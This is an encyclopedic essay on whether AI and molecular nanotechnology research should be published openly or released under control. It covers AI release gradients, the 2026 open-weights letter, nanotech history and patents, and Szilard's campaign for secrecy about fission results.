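# Open publication of AI and nanotechnology research, or release controlled by developers, companies or governments

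## What can be released and who can hold it back

Open publication means making a result, method, computer code or working model available to anyone, with no check on who receives it. Most science works this way. The practice becomes contentious when research is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm. Software that writes fluent text, for example, can write a translation or a phishing email. People have long argued over whether inventors in two fields, artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology, should publish, keep their work secret, sell supervised access or leave the decision to a government. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules precisely. The argument dates from the 1980s for nanotechnology and from the 2010s for AI. AI is in daily use and molecular nanotechnology is still a proposal,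 but much of the reasoning applies to both.

### Ideas, files and machines

A developer can release some parts of a project and keep others. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and research groups, lists the parts in its publication guidance: the research insight, the data, the model, the code, and the interface for using the finished system. The most important consideration for each part is whether anyone can take it back after release.

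Nobody can take back an idea once it is public. Sometimes the valuable part is the news that something works, because rivals learn from it which line of research will succeed. Partnership on AI warns that in some cases even announcing a new capability could be dangerous. A paper also reveals the method, and although researchers can leave out details before publishing, a later retraction only withdraws their endorsement and does not remove existing copies. Code and data cannot be recalled either once people have downloaded them, though developers can trim them more before release. For example, code that trains a model on one graphics processor is much less useful to an abuser than code that spreads the training over hundreds, and a small sample of the data may let others check a result without letting them train a rival system.

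A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, including by switching off its safety filters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A developer who regrets releasing the weights can delete the original file, but the copies others have downloaded remain. Weights can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Limiting downloads to approved researchers makes the weights harder to get, but the developer cannot see whom those researchers pass the file to.

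Structured access lets people use a technology through an interface its owner controls, without giving them the technology itself. The owner can cut off a user, cap the number of requests or close the service, which makes this the only form of release that is largely reversible. The owner can't take back what users have already learnt through the interface. The research collective EleutherAI, for example, used its testing software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models just by sending them queries.

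A physical tool that cannot copy itself is usually the easiest thing to hold back. Making another takes materials and skill, the seller can keep a list of buyers, and the police can seize it.

### From secrecy to full openness

Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, arranged the options for releasing AI in six steps, using systems announced between 2018 and 2022. The steps still describe the choices, even though those systems are now historical.

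| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Staged release | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Use through a website or chat service | The image generator Midjourney |
| Access by API (a connection for other people's programs) | Queries in bulk, sometimes further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
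| Downloadable | The weights, with some components held back | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM, built by over 1,000 researchers |

Staged release is a process, unlike the other options, which are end points. A developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse. Partnership on AI describes other ways to time a release. A developer can announce a fixed release date, set a date to reconsider, or hold the work until some event, such as when another group is about to publish the same thing.

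Solaiman describes a trade-off along the whole range from secrecy to openness, in which more openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but makes its use harder for anyone to control. A developer can release a closed model at any time but cannot take back the weights once people can download them, so a mistaken refusal to publish is usually easier to correct than a mistaken publication. How much this should count depends on how much harm the delay does.

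### Who decides

The researcher decides first, and often alone. A scientist can withhold a result or decline to look for it. On a larger scale, the second choice is called relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing a technology or not pursuing the knowledge behind it. One researcher's restraint does not prevent others from publishing. If ten laboratories have the same result, it becomes public even if only one of them publishes, and that laboratory is likely to be the one that sees the least danger. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many parties can each act alone, the one that most underestimates the danger decides for all.

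Most people who build large AI models are employees, and their company owns the weights. Solaiman found that developers largely decided for themselves how to release their models, with no standards body to define a responsible release. A company may have good reasons for caution, but it also has products to protect. In one of Partnership on AI's cautionary scenarios, a firm protects its intellectual property and passes this off as social responsibility. In another, a firm delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor launches a similar system without safeguards in the meantime.

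Journals, conferences and funders can refuse a paper, ask for cuts or attach conditions to a grant. They can also pressure researchers to release more than they think is safe. Partnership on AI imagines a conference that rejects a careful team's paper for withholding data, and a grant that obliges researchers to publish everything, including parts they have come to consider risky. Their power to prevent publication is limited, because an author whose paper is rejected by a journal can post it online.

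Governments can forbid the release of research. In the United States, authorized officials may release sensitive information in full, release part of it, or keep it secret. Information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning the law treats it as classified from the start until a formal review clears it. These powers mostly apply only within the country's borders. International bodies have only the powers that states give them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear material but does not vet physics papers.

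Anyone deciding whether to release research has to estimate its marginal risk, offence–defence balance and replication lag. The marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, so republishing a recipe that any library holds adds little. The offence–defence balance is whether the knowledge helps those who would cause harm more than those who would prevent it. The replication lag is the time between one group achieving a result and others reproducing it, with or without publication. Partnership on AI expects withholding to reduce the number of people able to misuse the work and to give people time to prepare, but not to prevent misuse permanently. If the replication lag is short, withholding gives them little extra time.

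### Why scientists publish by default

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of shared ownership in science in a 1942 essay on the norms of science. Under one of these norms, which he called "communism" in a non-political sense, findings belong to the whole scientific community. Merton's reason was that every discoverer has built on the work of others. The discoverer keeps only recognition. Boyle's law, for example, carries Boyle's name, but his heirs had no say over who could use it.

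Scientists are expected to publish their findings, and credit goes to whoever does so first. A scientist who withholds a dangerous result therefore breaks a norm and risks losing the credit to a rival. Publication also lets colleagues find and correct errors. Partnership on AI argues that openness can be especially valuable for high-stakes research, because it lets other people work on countermeasures and lets the public debate the risk.

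Partnership on AI has also proposed a way for researchers to claim credit for a result before they publish it. The author publishes a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters computed from the text that reveals nothing about its contents. When the paper appears, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the author had the result on the earlier date. This would protect a claim to priority, but colleagues still could not check the paper for errors until it came out.

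### Molecular nanotechnology

The idea goes back to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Feynman calculated that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if the print were 25,000 times smaller, speculated about tiny movable machines, and asked whether physical means could produce any chemical substance. The engineer K. Eric Drexler later proposed a route that starts with protein design in *Molecular Engineering* (1981). Chemists who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery that would hold reactive chemical groups in position with atomic precision.

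Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the proposal to the general public. Its central device is the assembler, which would hold reactive molecules and control exactly when and where they bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, compares it to an industrial robot. Drexler's later designs replace the free-moving assembler with a "nanofactory". GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) describes this as a programmable machine of desktop size or larger that would make objects from data files, much as a 3D printer does, by guiding molecules into place.

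A machine that can build almost anything can presumably copy itself, which raises fears of "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. Drexler told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that this could happen only through deliberate design. He thought other dangers were more likely and more immediate, and GiveWell worried most about the cheap mass production of weapons. Self-copying would also make these machines harder to withhold than most physical tools. Drexler calculated that such production systems could double their capacity in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), so a buyer with one nanofactory and a supply of raw material would soon no longer need the seller. Drexler suggests building nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons, which resembles structured access applied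 to hardware.

Scientists have long disagreed about whether the atom-positioning machines Drexler proposed could work. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (Zhong, Ihle and colleagues, 2021) sums up the main objection, which is that the "fingers" needed to position atoms would be too "fat" and too "sticky" for controlled chemistry. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was Drexler's best-known critic. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence that such machines were possible. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict what future factories could do. GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

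Meanwhile, the word "nanotechnology" had acquired what *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) called a "strange dual meaning". The US government defines it as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That includes carbon nanotubes and other nanomaterials that chemists make in bulk without programmable machines. *Steps to Designing AI-Empowered Nanotechnology* (Umbrello, 2019) calls this "normal nanotechnology" and describes a billion-dollar industry, while scholarship on molecular manufacturing had nearly ceased. The catastrophic risks that people debate concern Drexler's version. GiveWell had not come across any argument that other kinds of nanotechnology posed such risks on a global scale.

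Laboratory work on Drexler's version has advanced recently. The clearest results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with Canadian government support. They rely on a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that normally passes a sharp metal tip over a surface to image its atoms or move them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed arrangement, in which tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat piece of silicon is the probe. Each molecule images the silicon above it and can also serve as a tool. When the operator brings the two together with no voltage applied, a chemical bond forms, and when they are pulled apart, an atom moves from one to the other. In 27 of 28 trials, this removed a single chosen hydrogen atom.

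Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add atoms, placing pairs of carbon atoms at prepared sites on silicon. They drew an X out of nine pairs and extended some pairs into chains of four. Individual steps succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time, which is impressive for chemistry done one bond at a time but poor for manufacturing. At 93 per cent a step, with independent failures and no repairs, a nine-step pattern would come out right about half the time and a hundred-step pattern less than once in a thousand attempts. On bare silicon, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, at first got the outcome they wanted in only 40 to 60 per cent of attempts, which limited them to about five steps in a row. They then redesigned the tool molecule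 to favour removing silicon atoms, and it did so in all 163 recorded attempts. They used it to cut structures of about ten atoms and sometimes to pick up a stray atom, a rudimentary form of error correction.

The "sticky fingers" objection is therefore somewhat weaker, at least for a few reactions of hydrogen, carbon and silicon. But a factory is still very far off. The carbon experiments ran at four degrees above absolute zero, and their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. Drexler's design requires devices that each perform over a million operations a second and together assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Automation may help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Even *Engines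 of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic survey of the field, calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

The Ottawa group has published the structure of its tool molecules, its procedures and its failure counts, following the norms of open science. Nobody has yet had a nanofactory to release or withhold, so evidence of how people behave when they hold something dangerous has to come from biology, nuclear physics, cryptography and AI.

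## The case for open publication

### Secrecy and error

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz helped the United States work out how to stop missile warheads burning up as they re-entered the atmosphere. He came to believe that secret military research in peacetime weakens the country that relies on it. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, published his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), which defines openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". The essay ends by discussing AI, genetic engineering and self-copying assemblers, each of which Kantrowitz expected to have military uses comparable to those of nuclear weapons. He thought that living with these technologies would take much more openness than living with nuclear weapons had.

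The title adapts a remark by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who called secrecy the best weapon of a dictatorship and thought openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* recounts that near the end of the Second World War, Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss the atomic bomb in international meetings and so draw the Soviet Union into treaties. He failed to persuade them. Neither Bohr nor Kantrowitz denied that publishing helps adversaries. They called openness a weapon because they thought a democracy gains more from its own openness than its adversaries do.

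Kantrowitz's evidence for openness was evolutionary. He argued that open societies had survived and spread in a hostile world, and that technology had advanced fastest in the most open places, western Europe and America during the industrial revolution. This evidence is thin because those places also had coal, colonies and large markets, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of openness. He also cited glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, as a sign that the Soviet leadership had noticed the pattern, but the Soviet Union broke up two years later. Kantrowitz told Reason that he needed to know the history of secrecy better to make his case.

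Kantrowitz was more convincing on how secrecy slows research. He borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which people propose ideas and then reject the wrong ones. A newcomer with an odd idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, which is much harder when the project is secret. Mistakes also last longer in secret projects. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which anyone can correct without embarrassing a powerful person, from "cherished" errors, on which someone powerful has staked money or a reputation. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the dispute becomes political and the side with more influence wins. He expected the damage to be worst in ambitious projects, because small improvements need little new knowledge and can mostly follow a plan.

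Secrecy also protects people who abuse it. President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz thought this was like ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes, and he read the list as a guide to what officials actually use classification for. This abuse spreads slowly, as people see their colleagues get away with it, so a new organisation set up in an emergency can work well in secret for a while. Kantrowitz explained the success of secret science in the Second World War this way.

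His best example is cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, objected to open academic research on codes because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure, or produce codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz saw this as a reason for openness, because if a handful of mathematicians working in public could find what the best secret programmes abroad had missed, they could presumably find what the NSA had missed too. He proposed that governments fund small open programmes alongside their secret ones, with no contact between the two, as a check on what the insiders believed.

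The claim that secrecy increasingly damages an organisation over time is harder to support. The NSA had worked in secret for decades, yet it apparently knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop products in secret, often very well. Kantrowitz's argument partly accounts for companies, because he worried about work that faces neither public scrutiny nor a free market, and companies at least face a market. But customers only punish a company for harm that they notice and care about, and a dangerous technology may mostly hurt people who never bought it. If the harms of secrecy stay roughly constant instead of growing, a government could reasonably accept them for a technology that is dangerous enough.

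Kantrowitz's essay makes a good case for open debate about dangerous research and for outside review of it, but a much weaker one for publishing every technical detail. A citizen deciding whether the state should fund a laboratory that alters viruses needs to know that the laboratory exists, what it hopes to learn and how many accidents it has had, but not the virus's genetic sequence. Kantrowitz drew a similar line. He was happy to keep secret the positions of submarines and the designs of the decoys that missiles release to confuse defences, but he wanted the science behind decoys in the open. That line works well for missiles, because an attacker who understands the physics must still build or obtain one, but it works less well where the method is most of what an attacker lacks. Kantrowitz was also thinking of a rival superpower with excellent laboratories, which had less to learn from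 American journals than a small group without any laboratories would.

### Open-source nanotechnology

In *Nanotechnology: Six Lessons from Sept. 11*, a letter to the Foresight Institute's members written in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Drexler (2001) called openness "the safest strategy" for preventing the abuse of nanotechnology. His example was the fourth hijacked plane, which never reached its target because its passengers found out what had happened to the other three, made a plan together and fought back. He wrote that they had taken under two hours to solve the problem of airliners hitting buildings, "open source style". He wanted a defence against nanotechnology abuse that would work the same way, spread across many people like an immune system.

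He thought it naive to leave the problem to government or industry. Airport security was confiscating sharp objects even though anyone could break a pair of glasses and use the pieces, and officials had been surprised that anthrax leaked from sealed envelopes. He wrote that governments, with the possible exception of the military, have incentives that are too political and time horizons that are too short, and that the best they can do is carry out plans others have prepared. He also argued for acting quickly, because an advanced nanotechnology project would become cheaper and easier to hide the longer the world waited.

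The letter was also a fundraising appeal for cash or stock to match a $35,000 grant. More importantly, the passengers needed a warning that the hijackers would crash the plane into a building. Knowing how to hijack a plane would not have helped them. The example supports telling people quickly about a threat, which is close to what Kantrowitz wanted, but it gives little reason to publish designs that an attacker could use.

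Drexler's letter recommended a paper that did try to give such a reason. Bryan Bruns had introduced a draft of it in *Ask Nanodot*, a post on the Foresight Institute's discussion site, describing himself as a sociologist and not an expert in nanoscience. He had concluded that the "net impact" of open sourcing would be to make nanotechnology safer. *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development* (Bruns, 2001) assumed that good design could make nanotechnology safe in ordinary use, that nobody could keep it secret for long, and that the world would need defences against nanoweapons anyway.

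Open publication would help prevent everyday accidents. Most products of nanotechnology would be unable to copy themselves. Designers could make the rest depend on a "vitamin" or fuel that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from an outside computer, so that a stray machine would stop. If the designs were public, anyone could check for these precautions, and a large community would find faults that a small team had overlooked. Bruns pointed to the open-source versions of Unix, which had become known for their stability.

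Deliberate misuse is harder to answer. Bruns conceded that open designs might reach more abusers, and reach them sooner, and that abusers might find it easier to strip out the safety features. But he argued that secrecy would fail anyway, through spying, reverse engineering and the spread of ordinary scientific knowledge, so openness would not create a new kind of threat. He also argued that removing a well-designed safeguard would take a lot of skill. Licences could require anyone using the shared designs to follow safety rules such as the Foresight Guidelines, the institute's proposed code for the field, and the best tools would then have safety built in. Openness would also improve the defences, which Drexler had called "active shields", because more people could contribute ideas.

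These replies vary in strength. Even if secrecy must eventually fail, a secret that lasts twenty years gives defenders twenty years to prepare, and Bruns himself expected development to take decades. A licence restrains only people who worry about lawsuits. The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Bruns would then need another reason to expect openness in nanotechnology to favour defenders.

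Bruns added that development would be slow, and safeguards hard to remove, only as long as advanced AI was not available. He assumed that nanotechnology would progress faster than general-purpose AI, but the opposite has happened. Someone who wanted to redesign a safe assembler into an unsafe one might now get much of the expertise they lack from AI.

Bruns suggested mixing open and closed systems where open defences looked risky, rather than publishing everything. He imagined an assembler whose innermost hardware and software stayed closed and checked every program before running it, while anyone could write and share the programs. Secure factories might also make simple building blocks with limited abilities and send them out for people to assemble as they liked. This mix of open and closed parts is much closer to structured access than the phrase "open source" suggests, and it is probably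 the most useful idea in the paper. It does not settle who would own the closed part.

### Patents and private ownership

Bruns also worried about companies taking shared knowledge private. This happened with RasMol, a program for displaying molecules on screen. Roger Sayle began it as a student project and gave it away in 1993 without conditions, and it spread to more than 15,000 sites. Companies then built commercial programs largely from his code. They kept copying his improvements but didn't share their own. Sayle later regretted not using a licence that would have obliged them to share.

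The engineer Joshua Pearce thought the same thing was happening to all of nanotechnology, in the ordinary sense of nanotubes and other nanomaterials. In *Physics: Make nanotechnology research open-source*, published in *Nature*, Pearce (2012) counted more than 1,600 US patents that mentioned single-walled carbon nanotubes. Some were extremely broad. Rice University held one on any material consisting of at least about 99 per cent nanotubes by weight, and Intel held one on a method of making almost any structure less than 50 nanometres across. A 2006 evaluation that Pearce cites found 8,557 claims in 446 nanotube patents, 420 of them on basic building blocks. Anyone who wanted to sell a product might need a handful of licences, and many licences were exclusive to one company. Litigation could be ruinous. A jury ordered Luna Innovations, which had assets of $20 million, to pay $36 million.

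Pearce (2013), in *Open-source nanotechnology*, put much of the blame on the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities keep ownership of taxpayer-funded inventions. He considered the timing unlucky because nanotechnology, unlike earlier fields, developed under this law. He wanted all publicly funded nanotechnology research to be free for everyone, and a moratorium on patents covering the fundamentals. He did not think this would stop companies from making money. Red Hat was earning more than $1 billion a year from services for software it gave away, and a team at the University of Münster had posted full instructions for building a scanning tunnelling microscope while keeping the right to sell the machine.

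Patent lawyers, who earn their living from the system, disagree. The law firm Foley replied that patent jungles exist in every industry and that some people would consider creating one to be good business planning. Patent counts can't settle the dispute because they show how many licences a company might need, not how many products companies gave up on. Patents also last about twenty years, so the earliest nanotube patents have expired.

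Pearce's complaint is less about secrecy than it first appears, because an inventor who wants a patent has to publish a description that lets other experts reproduce the invention. The patent restricts only who may use it. For a dangerous technology this is close to the worst combination, because honest firms stay away for fear of a lawsuit while criminals can read the patent for free. Pearce's remedy would let more honest firms use the technology. It would change little about what criminals can learn from patents, but it would give them more open designs and software to use.

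Some companies may be hurting themselves by publishing too little. In *Openness vs. secrecy in nanotechnology*, McMillan (2010) found that the number of papers a company published was a very significant predictor of the number of patents it obtained, and advised companies to behave more like universities. The study used Nanobank, a public database of some 600,000 scientific papers, 250,000 patents and more than 50,000 grants (Sciencebase, *Unlocking nano secrets*).

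A company with a large, talented research department will produce many papers and many patents, so publishing need not be the cause of the patents. Patenting could even lead to publishing, since a company that has already applied for a patent can publish the same work without losing anything. The economists Gans, Murray and Stern modelled how researchers and firms bargain over disclosure. They found that patents and papers can complement each other, and that stronger patent protection might lead firms to publish more. McMillan's result is also hard to combine with Pearce's, because McMillan counts patents as a measure of success and Pearce thinks there are far too many of them. Neither was studying dangerous research, so at most they show that openness has commercial benefits that a company might overlook.

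### Open-weight AI

In AI, the commercial and safety arguments for openness have merged. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The companies argue that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that open weights could do the same for AI. Schools, hospitals and small firms could build on a strong model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They could also keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. The companies add that more competition would spread the profits of AI more widely.

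The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models are not safe by default, since thieves can steal them and outsiders can't detect some of their failures. Many independent researchers looking at an open model should find more of its faults. This applies Kantrowitz's argument about cherished errors to companies, and it is a good argument because a developer has reasons not to look too hard for flaws in its own product.

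The letter is weaker on how to respond to harm. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That might be sensible for a hosted service, which its owner can shut down, but for downloaded weights the rules would come after the copies had spread.

Most of the signatories stand to gain from what they are asking for. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, described the first 25 as chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds, none of which sold access to a leading closed model. Nvidia benefits when thousands of organisations buy chips to run their own models. Cloud companies rent out computers for the same purpose, and software firms get cheaper models to build their products with. The letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which smaller developers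 can use to catch up with larger ones. It appeared while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones. Michele Catasta of the software company Replit, another signatory, told Fortune (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

Self-interest doesn't explain every company's position as well. OpenAI, which makes its money mainly from closed models, was among the 32 first-day signatories reported in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and Google joined later. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Signing demanded little of them, though, because the letter does not commit anyone to release anything. Anthropic,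 which also sells closed models, did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, which warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). That position also suits Anthropic's business. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and was keeping it shallow. The lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

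Scientists have less money at stake, and their argument is more precise. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) worked out which kinds of research a closed model undermines. They first point out that closed models change. On a test of recognising prime numbers, performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiments on them. The company behind a closed product may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the model, and an outsider who sees a good answer can't tell which part produced it. Closed products can also leave out information that researchers need. To judge how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis, for example, they usually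 want the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, but a chat window shows only the text.

Some research can be done without access to a model's weights. A proof that passes a computer check is valid even if a closed model wrote it, and one example is enough to show that a model can do something. But a researcher who wants to compare two models fairly, or to trace a behaviour to its cause inside the network, will struggle without the weights. Researchers seem to adapt their questions to the access they have. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined a sample of papers and found that researchers using closed models did almost nothing except prompt them, while those using open models could retrain them or examine their inner workings.

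Some research requires more than open weights. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen it in training needs the training data. The research institute Ai2 publishes data, code and intermediate versions of its models for this reason, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) also calls for more than weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists independent replication among the benefits of open release, but notes that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights alone. Many companies that call their models open therefore provide only part of what researchers need.

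Companies could give scientists much of what they need without a public release by keeping old versions available, letting researchers choose exactly which one to test, and switching off hidden additions to the model. Michaelov and colleagues suggest all three, but knew of no company that offered the first two with reliable assurances. Many studies of how models work can use an older open model instead of the latest one. But an older model doesn't help someone who wants to check a developer's claims about its newest and most powerful system. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness by default even for the newest systems, because precaution would otherwise leave everyone dependent on a handful of firms.

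User control is the benefit that supervised access can't reproduce. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to another company, and it can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. A hospital that rents access has to rely on the supplier's promise to protect its records and keep that version available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts local control of sensitive data among the main advantages of open weights, along with wider testing and access for poorer regions. It suggests that these advantages may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The signatories of the July letter ask for the same freedom however dangerous a model's capabilities are.

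## The case for restraint by researchers themselves

Researchers usually see what their discoveries could do before any official does, so some conclude that they should decide what to withhold without waiting for an order. The best-known example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried in 1939 and 1940 to persuade colleagues in four countries not to publish their findings on nuclear fission.

### Szilard's campaign

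Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanism he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had patented the idea.

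Szilard learned of fission in January 1939, and uranium seemed to be the element he had been searching for. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep the subject quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In his memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unproven danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

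In March, experiments at Columbia showed that fission does release neutrons, and German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him and he accepted the decision. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would still send their papers to journals, so that each author had a dated claim to priority, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

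Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, refused. His team had already announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. As far as he knew, the proposed agreement came from two refugees on the margins of Columbia, and he expected someone to break it. If a rival published first, his team might also lose the money it needed for research on nuclear power. An American news service had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had made the same discovery weeks earlier, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

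Poor communication had made this outcome more likely. Szilard first wrote to Joliot in February, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and the French heard nothing more for weeks. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. Columbia then gave up on secrecy, partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois the results in confidence. Rabi discovered that the man knew them and concluded that they had leaked, which helped persuade the department head, George Pegram, to publish.

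The war did more for secrecy than Szilard's arguments had. After September 1939 physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly kept publishing, and their government showed little interest. At a federal uranium committee's first meeting, in October 1939, an army officer told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor, but he also used the paper as a threat. In a letter that reached the White House, Einstein warned that it would be published unless someone held it up.

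In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element now called plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Then two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making it, because they had not seen the connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Physicists who would have refused six months earlier agreed, as France was collapsing. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission, without any official taking part. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose their priority.

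### What the graphite figure was worth

The best-known result that Fermi withheld concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he withheld it when Pegram asked him to.

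In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how the German project came to depend on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombing and commando raids kept interrupting supplies. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree. They recalculated the measurements in the German reports with modern data. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a higher figure means more absorption. The modern value for pure carbon in these experiments is about 3.15. Fermi's figure was 3.0, but it was almost certainly right by accident, because he measured commercial graphite, whose impurities should have pushed the figure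 up, with a method that underestimated absorption. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe used too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons and missed traces of boron in his graphite. He got 7.5, close to the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls making a similar point, that Bothe measured correctly but his "pure" graphite was impure.

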